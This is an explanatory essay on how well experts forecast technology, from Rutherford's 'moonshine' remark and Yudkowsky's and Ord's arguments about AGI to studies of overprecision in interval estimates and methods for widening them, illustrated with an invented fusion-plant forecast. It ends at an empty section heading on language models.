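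Szilard had only an idea the next morning, and he didn't know which element would work, though the story is often told as if he had already overturned Rutherford's forecast. He suspected beryllium, because physicists were using a wrong figure for the mass of helium. He applied for a patent in 1934 and tried without success to raise £2,000 to test the elements one by one. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, asking to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work. A few weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn had found that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron, and he cancelled the request. Szilard had more reason than anyone to think Rutherford wrong, yet he gave up just before he learned of the discovery that proved his own idea right. The first self-sustaining chain reaction took place in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

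### Fermi and Wright

Once Szilard knew about fission, he wanted physicists to keep quiet about a possible chain reaction. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to speak to Fermi, and Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When the two of them went to ask why, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium gave off neutrons when it split and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said 10%, and Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it.

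Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons on 3 March 1939 and found them in an afternoon. Less than four years after the conversation, a team directed by Fermi built the first reactor. Szilard gave this account of the conversation on tapes made about twenty years later.

Wright's remark comes from a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France. He said that ten years earlier hardly anyone still believed in flight, and admitted that he had told his brother Orville in 1901, two years before the two of them flew, that men wouldn't fly for fifty years.

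### What Yudkowsky and Ord conclude

Yudkowsky used these cases in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, to argue that major inventions very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people who go on to make them. On his account, someone who says "fifty years" usually means that they can't see how to do the thing, and this feels much the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two. People outside the leading project know less than its members, so they are even less likely to foresee the invention.

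The title of Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to how an alarm helps people who have already noticed smoke. It tells them little they don't know, but it lets them leave the building without looking foolish. Yudkowsky expects no equally clear signal before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). His historical argument is mainly about how wide forecast intervals should be. If an invention feels fifty years away however far off it really is, that feeling isn't evidence that it is near or far, but it is a reason to distrust anyone who claims to know the date.

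The philosopher Toby Ord draws a more modest conclusion from the same three cases in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He thinks people should be sceptical of a technology that eminent scientists reject, but that scientists have been wrong too often for anyone to bet their life on such a verdict.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke distinguished two mistakes that neither writer separates. In a failure of nerve, a forecaster has all the facts needed to see that something is possible but refuses to accept the conclusion. Clarke said the astronomers and engineers who ruled out flight and space travel made this mistake. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke classed Rutherford's mistake as this kind.

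A failure of nerve closely resembles the absurdity bias that Yudkowsky described, in which an impression overrides known physical laws. Better reasoning could correct it. But Rutherford could not have calculated in 1933 that uranium undergoes fission. He could only have assigned some probability to discoveries he couldn't name. Fermi did so, and it is hard to accuse him of either failure.

### Do the cases hold up?

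The essay *Failures in technology forecasting?* agrees with much of what Ord and Yudkowsky conclude, but finds the cases less clear-cut than they suggest. Much of its evidence comes from Ord's own footnotes.

According to one footnote, Rutherford's confidence annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford had called impossible. The essay argues that this makes the forecast less embarrassing, because no one was about to come up with the idea otherwise. A reader replied that it makes matters worse, because the future is even harder to predict if dismissing a discovery can set it off. The reader is right about predictability in general, but an expert whose forecast is wrong because he published it has made a different mistake from one who misjudged the physics.

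Another footnote mentions the historian John Jenkin's suggestion that Rutherford was deliberately hiding what he saw as a potential weapon. This is plausible, since Rutherford told a public meeting in 1916 that he hoped nobody would learn to release this energy until people could live in peace, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid of what might happen. But Badash and colleagues attribute the moonshine remark to irritation with wild newspaper stories. They also report that he privately told an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, not to worry, because on such an old planet atoms would have disintegrated in this way long ago if they could be made to. He had no obvious reason to mislead Smithells. He could have changed his mind after Chadwick found the neutron, but the simpler explanation is that he meant what he said.

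Ord thinks the lesson holds even if Rutherford was bluffing, because the public still couldn't rely on what a leading authority said. But that is a reason to distrust experts only when they have a motive to conceal something.

The full story changes Fermi's case the most. He gave this event a 10% chance, and if events he rated at 10% happened about one time in ten, he was calibrated and this was one of those times. Nobody can tell from one forecast whether he was calibrated, and the essay points out that we would need a fair sample of his others.

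Readers objected that a listener who takes "remote" to mean one in a thousand is as badly misled as if Fermi had got the number wrong. The essay's reply was that the listener can ask for a number, as Rabi did, but this works only if somebody asks and the expert is willing to answer. Readers also objected that 10% itself shows how little Fermi knew, because a physicist with the missing facts would have given a figure close to 100%. That may be true, but a forecaster can be badly informed and still calibrated, like someone who forecasts tomorrow's weather from long-run averages. Fermi's 10% is therefore good evidence that the chain reaction was hard to foresee, but poor evidence that he was overconfident.

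Wright's remark is the weakest of the three as evidence about experts. He made it in private, and we know of it only from a speech he gave seven years later, when the story made his achievement more impressive. He may have embellished it, misremembered it, or said it in frustration without meaning it as a forecast. A critic of the essay objected that these are only guesses and that nothing shows the story is false. Another reader thought that almost any failed forecast would look less serious after this much scrutiny. That worry is reasonable, and successful forecasts would need the same scrutiny. Some of them would surely turn out to be lucky or vague.

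Ord also mentions a long list of eminent scientists who thought flight was impossible or decades away. The essay reports a check of the first and last quotations on one such list. The first seemed genuine, but a quick search for the last found only pages of inspirational quotations that gave no source.

Yudkowsky remarks that most people learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. But governments had gone to great lengths to hide the work, and even Harry Truman didn't know of it as US vice-president, though Soviet leaders did. The public's surprise is therefore better evidence of wartime secrecy than of poor forecasting. Physicists' views in 1939 are more useful evidence about forecasting, because the discovery of fission was public. Badash and colleagues found that a bomb was widely discussed that year, but that nuclear physicists thought it too distant to need careful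 thought and expected the next generation to build it, if anyone did, when in fact it took six years. This finding supports Yudkowsky better than the stories he chose, because it describes the attitude of a whole profession and doesn't depend on one man's memory.

### Why four examples can't give a failure rate

How the examples were chosen matters more than any of these details. Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the same few cases. *Failures in technology forecasting?* counts four, treating nuclear engineering as a separate case. None of the three writers claims to have chosen the cases at random.

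Suppose the archives contain 1,000 confident dismissals of a technology by experts, and experts are right 99% of the time. About ten of the dismissals will be wrong, and the chance that a search could find at least four wrong ones is roughly 99%. If experts are right only 1% of the time, the search will also succeed. Finding four failures is almost equally likely in both cases, so it is almost no evidence for either. Drawing four dismissals at random and finding all of them wrong would be strong evidence, because the chance of that is about 96% if experts are right 1% of the time and one in 100 million if they are right 99% of the time.

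Hand-picked examples can still set a lower limit on how often inventions surprise people, if the examples come from a small set. One reader suggested imagining a list of the hundred most important inventions in history. If aircraft and nuclear weapons are both on it, and both surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2% of important inventions were surprises. That is enough for Ord's argument, because nobody should bet their life on a judgement that fails one time in fifty, but it doesn't come close to establishing Yudkowsky's claim that such surprises happen "very often".

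There are just as many stories about forecasters who expected too much. Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the United Nations' 1955 conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. More than seventy years later, no fusion plant sells electricity. Henry Ford predicted in 1940 that a combined aeroplane and motor car was coming, and hardly anyone owns one. These examples are as hand-picked as Rutherford's, so comparing the two lists can't show how often forecasters expect too much or too little. Measuring that requires grading every forecast in some collection.

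### The Year 2000 and other graded collections

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a military strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they called very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts from several fields to grade each forecast on a scale from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the expert wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

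*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), a review written for the charitable funder then called Open Philanthropy, reports that about 45% of the forecasts it assessed passed. The best included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation were among the worst.

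Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser concluded that they were claiming more than a good chance (perhaps 65% to 90%) for most of the items. His evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five". That range, from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, corresponds to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so the items on the main list must have seemed more than 83% likely.

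We can compare the two well-informed enthusiasts' record on this list with maximum entropy, the standard that Yudkowsky says the absurdity heuristic failed to meet. Here, maximum entropy means giving every item a 50% chance, which results in an average penalty of 0.69 under the log score. If the enthusiasts gave each item 90% and 45% came true, their average penalty is 1.31. Even if they meant only 65%, their penalty is 0.77, which is still worse than that of someone who claimed to know nothing.

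The grading was rough, however, because many items were so vague that the judges disagreed about them. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts to assess the same list, so it is hard to say how difficult the forecasts were. Kahn and Wiener also described their book as a framework for speculation and denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

Magazine journalists seem to have done worse. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 breakthroughs predicted by MIT's *Technology Review* and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years. But $10 billion is a demanding test, because a technology can work and matter a good deal to its users without selling that much.

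Medical experts did much better on an easier test. In 2001 a panel forecast the chances of various breakthroughs in Alzheimer's disease and heart disease over the next 20 years. *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) reports that a second panel judged the results in 2017. It found 15 of 17 predictions close to correct or "directionally correct", and two wrong. The first panel had also failed to predict three breakthroughs that occurred.

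Those three omissions matter because most collections of forecasts can't reveal any. *The Year 2000* and *Technology Review* listed things that their authors expected to happen. Such a list can show that people expected too much, but its hit rate can't show whether they laughed at an idea and left it out. Low hit rates on published predictions are therefore weak evidence that absurdity bias is rare, though they do show that believing every exciting forecast would have been a poor way to correct for it.

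### Errors about quantities

Energy forecasts have missed in both directions. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviewed forecasts made from 1950 to 1980 of US energy use in 2000. Most were too high, and the forecasters systematically understated their uncertainty. They failed to foresee how much more efficient the economy would become after the oil embargoes of the 1970s. Their error was overprecision, because they trusted a projected trend too much. Absurdity bias does not explain it, since there is nothing absurd about better insulation or more fuel-efficient cars.

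Forecasters have tended to underestimate how far the costs of solar power and batteries would fall. According to *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), recent studies find that many projections remain too pessimistic, particularly for these two technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which models based on experience curves, which relate falling costs to cumulative production, predicted energy costs better than experts did. The experts may have found very cheap solar power hard to believe or just underestimated the effect of steady growth, and we can't tell which from the size of the error.

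The overall hit rate of long-range forecasts is hard to measure. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies that had graded large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned another himself. He concluded that he could learn little from any of them. Some forecasts were clear enough to grade, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (it reached about 370). Others were too vague to grade. A forecast from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count.

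Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their success rates hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but far too confident if they gave each one 90%. Few studies included a simple forecast for comparison, such as a straight extrapolation, to show how hard the questions were. Hardly anyone had arranged to check the results, so the forecasters had little to lose by being wrong.

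### How often progress jumps

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by ignoring what people said and measuring how often technology departed from its previous trend. The research group AI Impacts did this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) for 38 trends, including building heights, explosive power and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

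The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years' worth of progress in five, so the jump counts as 95 years. Jumps of at least ten years appeared in 20 of the trends. The researchers also asked whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a jump to stand out from it. By that stricter standard, 12 trends had a jump of at least a century, and ten separate events caused all of these jumps.

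The Eiffel Tower represented about 10,000 years of progress in the height of the tallest structure ever built. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit of weight, but they didn't clearly improve the energy released per dollar. Airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 had only one jump of more than ten years' progress, a 19-year jump in 1956. Because that series starts in 1903, it can't show how abrupt the Wrights' first flight was. The rating of the best chess program had no jump of ten years' progress, and AlexNet, a celebrated image-recognition system of 2012, didn't produce one either.

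AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Each trend averaged 0.001 clear, century-sized jumps a year, or about a 5% chance of one over fifty years. That average includes long early periods with patchy data, and the modern rate could be higher. Still, 5% is a more useful starting point than an anecdote about Rutherford. It suggests that a forecaster who extends a trend will usually be about right, but should reserve a small probability for a very large jump.

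Forecasters can foresee a break in a trend, though. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of messages about 2,000 years ahead of its earlier trend. But newspapers had been following the project for some time, and the company had tried and failed to lay a cable the year before. Newspaper readers need not have been as astonished as someone who extrapolated from the speed of ships.

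### Separating absurdity bias from ordinary error

A test for absurdity bias has to compare strange claims with ordinary ones that the same forecasters thought equally likely. Suppose they gave each of 400 claims a 10% chance, and half of the claims sounded strange to people at the time. If 20% of the strange claims and 10% of the ordinary ones come true, the forecasters lowered their estimates too much for claims that sounded strange. If 20% of both groups come true, they underestimated both groups equally, so strangeness doesn't explain the error. If only 5% of the strange claims come true, they should have given more weight to how strange those claims sounded.

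Each group would also need at least about 200 claims to give researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the claims are independent. All the famous stories together supply far fewer.

Old forecasts are usable as evidence about absurdity bias only if someone recorded a reaction at the time, because people who grew up with satellite television can't reliably say how odd it sounded in 1967. Kahn and Wiener came close to recording such a reaction. Besides 100 very likely innovations and 25 less likely ones, they listed ten "radical possibilities" that they didn't expect by 2000, or perhaps ever. Albright graded only the 100 very likely innovations. Grading the radical possibilities would settle little, because even if each had a 10% chance, there would be a 35% chance that none came true.

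It would be easier to start with new forecasts. Metaculus and similar websites already record dated probabilities for precisely worded questions, including many about events that forecasters consider very unlikely. If each website asked a separate group of people to rate how strange each question sounded on the day it opened, the comparison could begin as soon as enough questions had closed. Questions about the next two years would provide results quickly, but questions about the distant, unprecedented technologies that Yudkowsky and Ord care about would take decades. The people who choose the questions would also have to include ideas they thought too silly to ask about.

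## Why people's intervals are too narrow, and what widens them

Psychologists can measure overprecision much more easily than absurdity bias. They ask people for intervals on questions with known answers, such as the length of the Nile, and count how often the intervals contain the answer. They have done this since the 1960s, and the intervals have nearly always been too narrow. Researchers still disagree about the cause and about how much of the error comes from the way they ask the question. Several techniques widen the intervals, but it is less clear whether they make people less confident.

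### How far the intervals miss

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa first reported the classic experiment in 1969. They asked students for several percentiles of each unknown quantity (Block and Harper, *Overconfidence in Estimation*, 1991). The students' 98% intervals should have missed 2% of the time but missed 42% of the time (Yaniv and Foster, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, 1997). Alpert and Raiffa implored their subjects to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", meaning percentiles (Soll, Palley and colleagues, *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, 2023), but warnings of this kind didn't solve the problem.

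Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for 95% intervals on 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. The intervals contained the truth 43% of the time, and no one was calibrated. To reach 95%, the intervals would have had to be at least 5 times wider for everyone, and 17 times wider for the median person.

A factor of 17 is much larger than one would expect from the hit rate alone. If people's errors followed a bell curve, someone with a 43% hit rate could reach 95% by making every interval about 3.5 times as wide. But in 5.5% of cases the true value was more than ten interval-widths from the middle of the interval. A forecaster who wants a real 95% interval has to allow for these rare, enormous errors, and she can't learn much about their size from her ordinary errors.

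Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) distinguished two ways intervals can go wrong. One is inconsistent width. Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve and her 80% intervals have the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. The narrow ones will contain the truth 48% of the time and the wide ones 94%, so her overall hit rate is 71%. Widening an interval that is already wide enough gains few hits, so the wide intervals don't make up for the narrow ones.

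Soll and Klayman concluded that inconsistency contributes to overconfidence, but that the main cause is intervals that are too narrow on average, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be. Under a bell curve, an 80% interval cut to 40% of its proper width contains the true answer 39% of the time. They found much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers and said how sure they were, a difference that later became important to critics of the whole method.

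### What expertise changes

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) tested whether people give better intervals on subjects they know. The participants were 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Everyone gave 90% intervals for 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This design kept differences in age or education from being mistaken for an effect of expertise.

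On percentage questions, experts had a hit rate of 44% and novices 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the opposite effects on the hit rate nearly cancelled out. On quantity questions, experts did slightly better, at 43% against 36%. Their intervals were again better centred, but no narrower than the novices'. McKenzie and colleagues suspected that the students had trouble giving wide enough ranges for the IT quantities, whose true values averaged over 27 billion.

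The experts' knowledge was still useful. If a forecaster halves both her typical error and the width of her intervals, her hit rate stays the same but her interval score halves, and a lower score is better. But the experts didn't have a better sense of how much they didn't know. People who consult experts don't expect this. When McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to predict the results for the percentage questions, the students expected hit rates of about 75% from experts and 48% from novices. Their estimate for novices was close to the truth.

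These questions were about familiar fields, not the experts' daily work, but professionals predicting exchange rates in another study did no better. Their 90% intervals for one day and one week ahead contained the actual rate 40% to 56% of the time, about as often as those of well-informed novices. A fusion expert may therefore give a better central date than an outsider but not a more trustworthy range.

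### Anchors and small samples

One explanation is anchoring. A forecaster starts from a best guess and moves away from it in each direction, stopping at the first value that seems a plausible bound. Other plausible bounds lie farther out, so her interval is too narrow on both sides.

If anchoring on a best guess were the main cause of narrow intervals, asking for the best guess first should make them worse. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, ran three experiments in which some people gave a best guess before the ends of their interval and others gave it last. The order made no difference to calibration. Soll and Klayman had also found that order didn't matter, and Block and Harper found that writing down a best guess first reduced overprecision. These results don't rule out anchoring, because people may settle on a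 best guess in their heads whatever they are asked first, but they suggest that a forecaster gains little from just postponing the best guess.

Another explanation is that people think of too few cases. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how long a new kind of power plant takes to build. She remembers four comparable plants and gives the range from the quickest to the slowest. If the four and the new plant are random draws from the same population, the new one has only a 60% chance of falling inside that range. In general, the range of *n* past cases contains the next one with probability (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so she would need 19 cases for a 90% interval. Few people can remember that many comparable cases, and an unprecedented technology may have fewer than four.

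People also look harder for reasons they are right than for reasons they are wrong. In *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (2022), Berkeley psychologist Don Moore argues that people are overprecise because there are many ways to be wrong and they don't consider them all. Suppose a forecast could fail in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance. The chance of at least one failure is 40%, but a forecaster who thinks of only three of them will estimate 14%, even if she judges each of those three correctly. The theory fits new technology especially well, because nobody has yet seen most of the ways in which such a forecast can fail.

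### Knowing that one doesn't know

Soll and colleagues mostly reject the idea that people's intervals are too narrow because they are unaware of their ignorance. They distinguish variation in the world from a person's ignorance about it. Commuting times in Philadelphia vary, so even someone with perfect census data can't be sure how long a randomly chosen worker's journey takes. Someone without the data also doesn't know the average or the spread, so her distribution should be wider than the real one.

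In three experiments, Soll and colleagues found that participants had a reasonable idea of how much the world varies, as their distributions were roughly as concentrated as the real ones. Participants also knew their knowledge was incomplete, but they didn't widen their distributions enough to allow for it.

Forecasters who ignore their uncertainty about an average can make their intervals much too narrow. Suppose the daily high temperature in a foreign city in May follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. A forecaster knows this spread but has to guess the average, and her guesses have a standard error of 4 degrees. If she allows only for the daily variation, her 90% interval extends 6.6 degrees either side of her guess and contains the actual temperature 76% of the time. To reach 90%, it would have to extend 9.3 degrees either side. If the standard error of her guesses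 were 8 degrees, the narrower interval would contain the temperature only 54% of the time, which is close to the laboratory results.

This also explains a finding that seems to contradict the others. In *Wide of the Mark* (2015), Moore, Carter and Yang asked people about chance devices, such as a board on which a ball bounces off pegs into one of several bins. People thought the outcomes were more spread out than they were, yet their confidence intervals were too narrow because they hadn't allowed enough for their own errors about the device. Similarly, if the forecaster in the temperature example made her first interval 10% wider, her distribution would be wider than the real one, but her hit rate would be only 80%. So *Wide of the Mark* is evidence that people don't generally underestimate how much the world varies, but it doesn't show that their intervals are wide enough.

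A forecaster can apply the same distinction to a technology. She might make her range for a fusion plant as wide as the range of outcomes for past large engineering projects, which often take twice as long as planned. She would need to widen it further, because she doesn't know whether a fusion plant will behave like those projects.

### Do people give guesses instead of intervals?

Another explanation is that people don't really try to give 90% intervals, because a wide interval is unhelpful. Yaniv and Foster described an earlier study in which they told people that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, "140–150" or "50–300". About 90% preferred the first, although it was wrong. A forecaster is also rewarded for a precise answer as soon as she gives it, but any penalty for being wrong comes later, if at all, and may not come in her lifetime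 if the forecast is about distant technology.

Yaniv and Foster found that people gave wider intervals when their errors were larger, with an average correlation of 0.76. A listener could use the width to estimate the likely size of the error, but couldn't assume that the interval almost certainly contained the truth. Asking for 95% confidence seemed to have little effect, because intervals were about as wide when other groups chose whatever precision they felt comfortable with or gave a best guess "plus or minus" some amount.

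The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern use this idea to challenge the usual conclusion that people are badly overconfident. They think people asked for an interval give a guess, which balances the chance of being right against how many alternatives the answer rules out. In their model, the value of a guess is its probability multiplied by a number *J* raised to the power of the share of alternatives it excludes. *J* is higher for people who care more about being informative.

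Suppose someone divides the possible populations of Britain into ten bands of ten million. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is between 60 and 80 million, which excludes eight bands, and a 90% chance that it is between 50 and 100 million, which excludes five. The first guess is worth 0.6 × *J*^0.8 and the second 0.9 × *J*^0.5, so she prefers the first if *J* is above about 3.9. She would then give a 60% interval when asked for a 90% one, even if her beliefs were perfectly calibrated. In Dorst and Mandelkern's simulations, simulated people with calibrated beliefs started to look overprecise when *J* reached 3 or 4.

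Their theory explains some results that are puzzling if people are just overconfident. In one study, people's 99% intervals were about as wide as their 75% intervals. In another, people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated that only six were right. Mandel and colleagues mention a study by Budescu and Du in which 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide. We would expect all of this if people gave much the same interval whatever percentage the researcher asked for.

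A reader replied that this is still a mistake, since the researcher asked for one thing and people gave another. Another said he would call it irrational if people understood the question and would earn more by being calibrated. Dorst answered that researchers rarely offer such rewards, partly because people can reach a 90% hit rate by giving useless intervals. But the interval score already solves this problem. An experiment that explained the score and paid people according to it would test Dorst and Mandelkern's theory much better than another set of unpaid trivia questions.

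There is also evidence of overprecision when people aren't asked for intervals. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Albert Mannes and Don Moore asked people to estimate a quantity and varied the penalties for guessing too high or too low. If each unit of overestimation is penalized three times as heavily as a unit of underestimation, the best answer is the 25th percentile of a person's beliefs. The less sure someone is, the further she should move down from her median. People moved less than they should have, given how much they actually knew. Nobody in this experiment had a reason to give an informative range, so the wish to be informative can't be the whole explanation for overprecision.

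A further objection applies to calibration tests in general. Dorst argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023) that rational people need not be calibrated on any particular test. If a quiz has many questions with surprising answers, even a reasonable person will look overconfident. Researchers should therefore work out how far rational people would deviate from perfect calibration on that quiz, and compare the results with that figure. This is a good reason not to call people irrational from a single hit rate. But the cause matters less to someone using a forecast, because 90% intervals that contain the truth half the time are misleading even if the person who gave them was reasonable.

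### Asking about each end separately

The simplest remedy is to ask for the two ends of an 80% interval separately. The researcher asks for a number that the truth has a 90% chance of being above, then for a number that it has a 90% chance of being below. Soll and Klayman found that this reduced overprecision, probably because people searched their memories twice. Dorst and Mandelkern cite a comparison in which the share of 80% intervals that contained the truth rose from 39% to 57%. They attribute the improvement to how informative each answer is. When the lower bound is the whole answer, a low one is no less informative than a high one.

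The improvement isn't reliable. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 people to forecast the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. Separate questions about the 5th and 95th percentiles produced wider intervals than a direct request for a 90% interval, averaging 33°F rather than 24°F. But the intervals contained the actual temperature 73.8% of the time with both methods.

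Some researchers let people choose an interval first and then ask how sure they are of it. In the four-step version, an expert gives the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, a best guess, and finally the probability that the truth lies within the range. The blog post *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study of this method in which experts were overconfident by 11.9 percentage points on average, equivalent to 80% intervals that contain the truth 68.1% of the time. The researchers called this a substantial improvement on earlier studies, but those studies asked different people different questions, which may account for some of the difference.

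### Filling in bins

Haran and colleagues proposed a more thorough method. They divided the whole range of possible answers into bins, such as 40–49°F and 50–59°F, with open-ended bins for extreme values. People gave each bin a probability, and these had to add up to 100%. A computer then built a 90% interval by starting with the most probable bin and adding neighbouring bins, including only part of the last one if all of it would take the total above 90%.

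In the Pittsburgh experiment, this raised the hit rate from 73.8% to 88.3%, and the intervals averaged 32°F. In a second experiment, on the temperature in Washington, the hit rate was 74% with bins and 29% without. Both results depend on very few outcomes, since everybody was forecasting nearly the same temperature. The third experiment is better evidence. In it, 334 people estimated when 20th-century American presidents were first elected, using bins for half of the questions and ordinary 90% intervals for the rest. Bins raised the hit rate from 54% to 77% and the average width from 18 years to 36.

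Haran and colleagues thought that bins made people consider outcomes they would otherwise have overlooked. But Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, pointed out that people who see a row of empty bins may feel they ought to put something in most of them, even those they consider impossible. That would widen the calculated interval without making anyone less confident.

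Hu and Simmons tested whether filling in bins reduces overconfidence. They asked people for a best guess about something nobody could look up, such as the points a team would score in an American football game two days later, and then randomly assigned some of them to fill in bins. Afterwards everyone answered the same questions about how likely their best guess was to be close, and in one study they could bet on it. In ten preregistered studies, filling in bins sometimes had no effect but usually made people more confident, the opposite of what Hu and Simmons had expected. They think that putting the largest probability next to one's own guess reinforces it.

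Bins can still be useful despite these results. Hu and Simmons measured confidence in a best guess, whereas someone planning for a new technology may care more about the whole range. If the intervals calculated from bins contain the truth more often, they are better, even if some of their width comes from people's reluctance to leave bins empty. But filling in bins doesn't necessarily make a forecaster more open-minded, and it may make her more willing to bet on her best guess than she was before.

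### A fusion forecast in bins

In this invented example, another forecaster considers the 100-megawatt fusion plant. When asked directly for an 80% interval, she says 2035 to 2049. She then assigns a probability to each remaining decade of this century, to later dates, and to never.

| When the plant enters service | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 3% | 3% |
| 2030s | 25% | 28% |
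| 2040s | 32% | 60% |
| 2050s | 14% | 74% |
| 2060s | 8% | 82% |
| 2070s | 5% | 87% |
| 2080s | 3% | 90% |
| 2090s | 2% | 92% |
| 2100 or later | 3% | 95% |
| Never | 5% | 100% |

If she spreads the probability evenly within each decade, her original interval contains half of the 2030s bin and all of the 2040s bin, or 44.5%. She had called it an 80% interval, so either the interval or the bins must be wrong.

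To get a new 80% interval, she can find her 10th and 90th percentiles. She gave 3% to dates before 2030, so she needs another 7% from the 25% she gave the 2030s. That puts the lower end 7/25 of the way through the decade, late in 2032. The upper end is the end of 2089, where the running total reaches 90%. The procedure that Haran and colleagues used starts with the 2040s, adds the 2030s, 2050s and 2060s to reach 79%, and takes the last 1% from the 2070s. The resulting interval runs from 2030 to the end of 2071, and is 15 years shorter because it leaves out most of the long tail of late dates. The two procedures usually give similar intervals for a temperature, but the intervals can differ considerably for a technology that might be delayed by generations.

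Her 90% interval has no definite upper end, because her 95th percentile falls at the boundary between "2100 or later" and "never".

The choice of bins can also affect her forecast. When Haran and colleagues divided the same range into 20 bins instead of 10, people put probability in more bins, but not enough more to make up for the bins being narrower, so their intervals shrank. If our forecaster's list had given every year until 2050 its own bin and put all later dates in one, she might well have given those later dates less than 40%. She can fill in a second list with different bins and check whether her two sets of answers differ greatly.

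She can also check the interval by imagining a choice between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if the plant enters service between late 2032 and the end of 2089, and the second if she draws a red ball from a bag with 80 red balls and 20 white ones. If she clearly prefers to bet on the plant, she thinks the interval is more than 80% likely to contain the date, and some of the figures in the outer bins don't reflect her beliefs. If she prefers the bag, even this interval is too narrow.

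### Looking for reasons to be wrong

When people assign probabilities to bins, they have to consider other outcomes but don't have to explain how those outcomes could happen. In a technique called considering the opposite, a forecaster writes down reasons her answer might be wrong before saying how confident she is. In an experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people chose between two answers to a question, and those who first listed evidence against their choice were less confident. Herzog and Hertwig asked people to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think about why, and make a second estimate. The average of the two was more accurate than the average of two estimates made without that instruction.

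These results are encouraging, but neither directly measures the width of an interval. A forecaster can improve her best guess and still give too narrow a range around it, as McKenzie and colleagues found with experts. If she is forecasting a date, she also needs reasons why her estimate could be too early and reasons why it could be too late. Ignorance should usually extend the range in both directions.

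A premortem is a more vivid version of the same exercise. Usually, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. A forecaster who expects a long wait for a fusion plant can instead imagine that it is 2046 and the plant exists, then write down how that happened. Perhaps a new magnet made reactors much smaller, or a government paid for five designs at once. She then imagines that no plant is in sight in 2046 and writes a second history. Finally, she checks whether her early and late bins hold enough probability to allow for both histories.

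The forecaster needs both histories because imagining an outcome tends to make it seem more likely, as Carroll found with the 1976 election. If she imagines only success, she may move her whole interval earlier without widening it. The histories should also be short, to avoid the conjunction fallacy. The aim is to find several routes to an early or late date rather than to perfect one. The argument for this procedure is that it resembles considering the opposite. She can reasonably use it to find possibilities she has neglected, but not to decide how many years to add to her interval.

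### Intervals stated by language models

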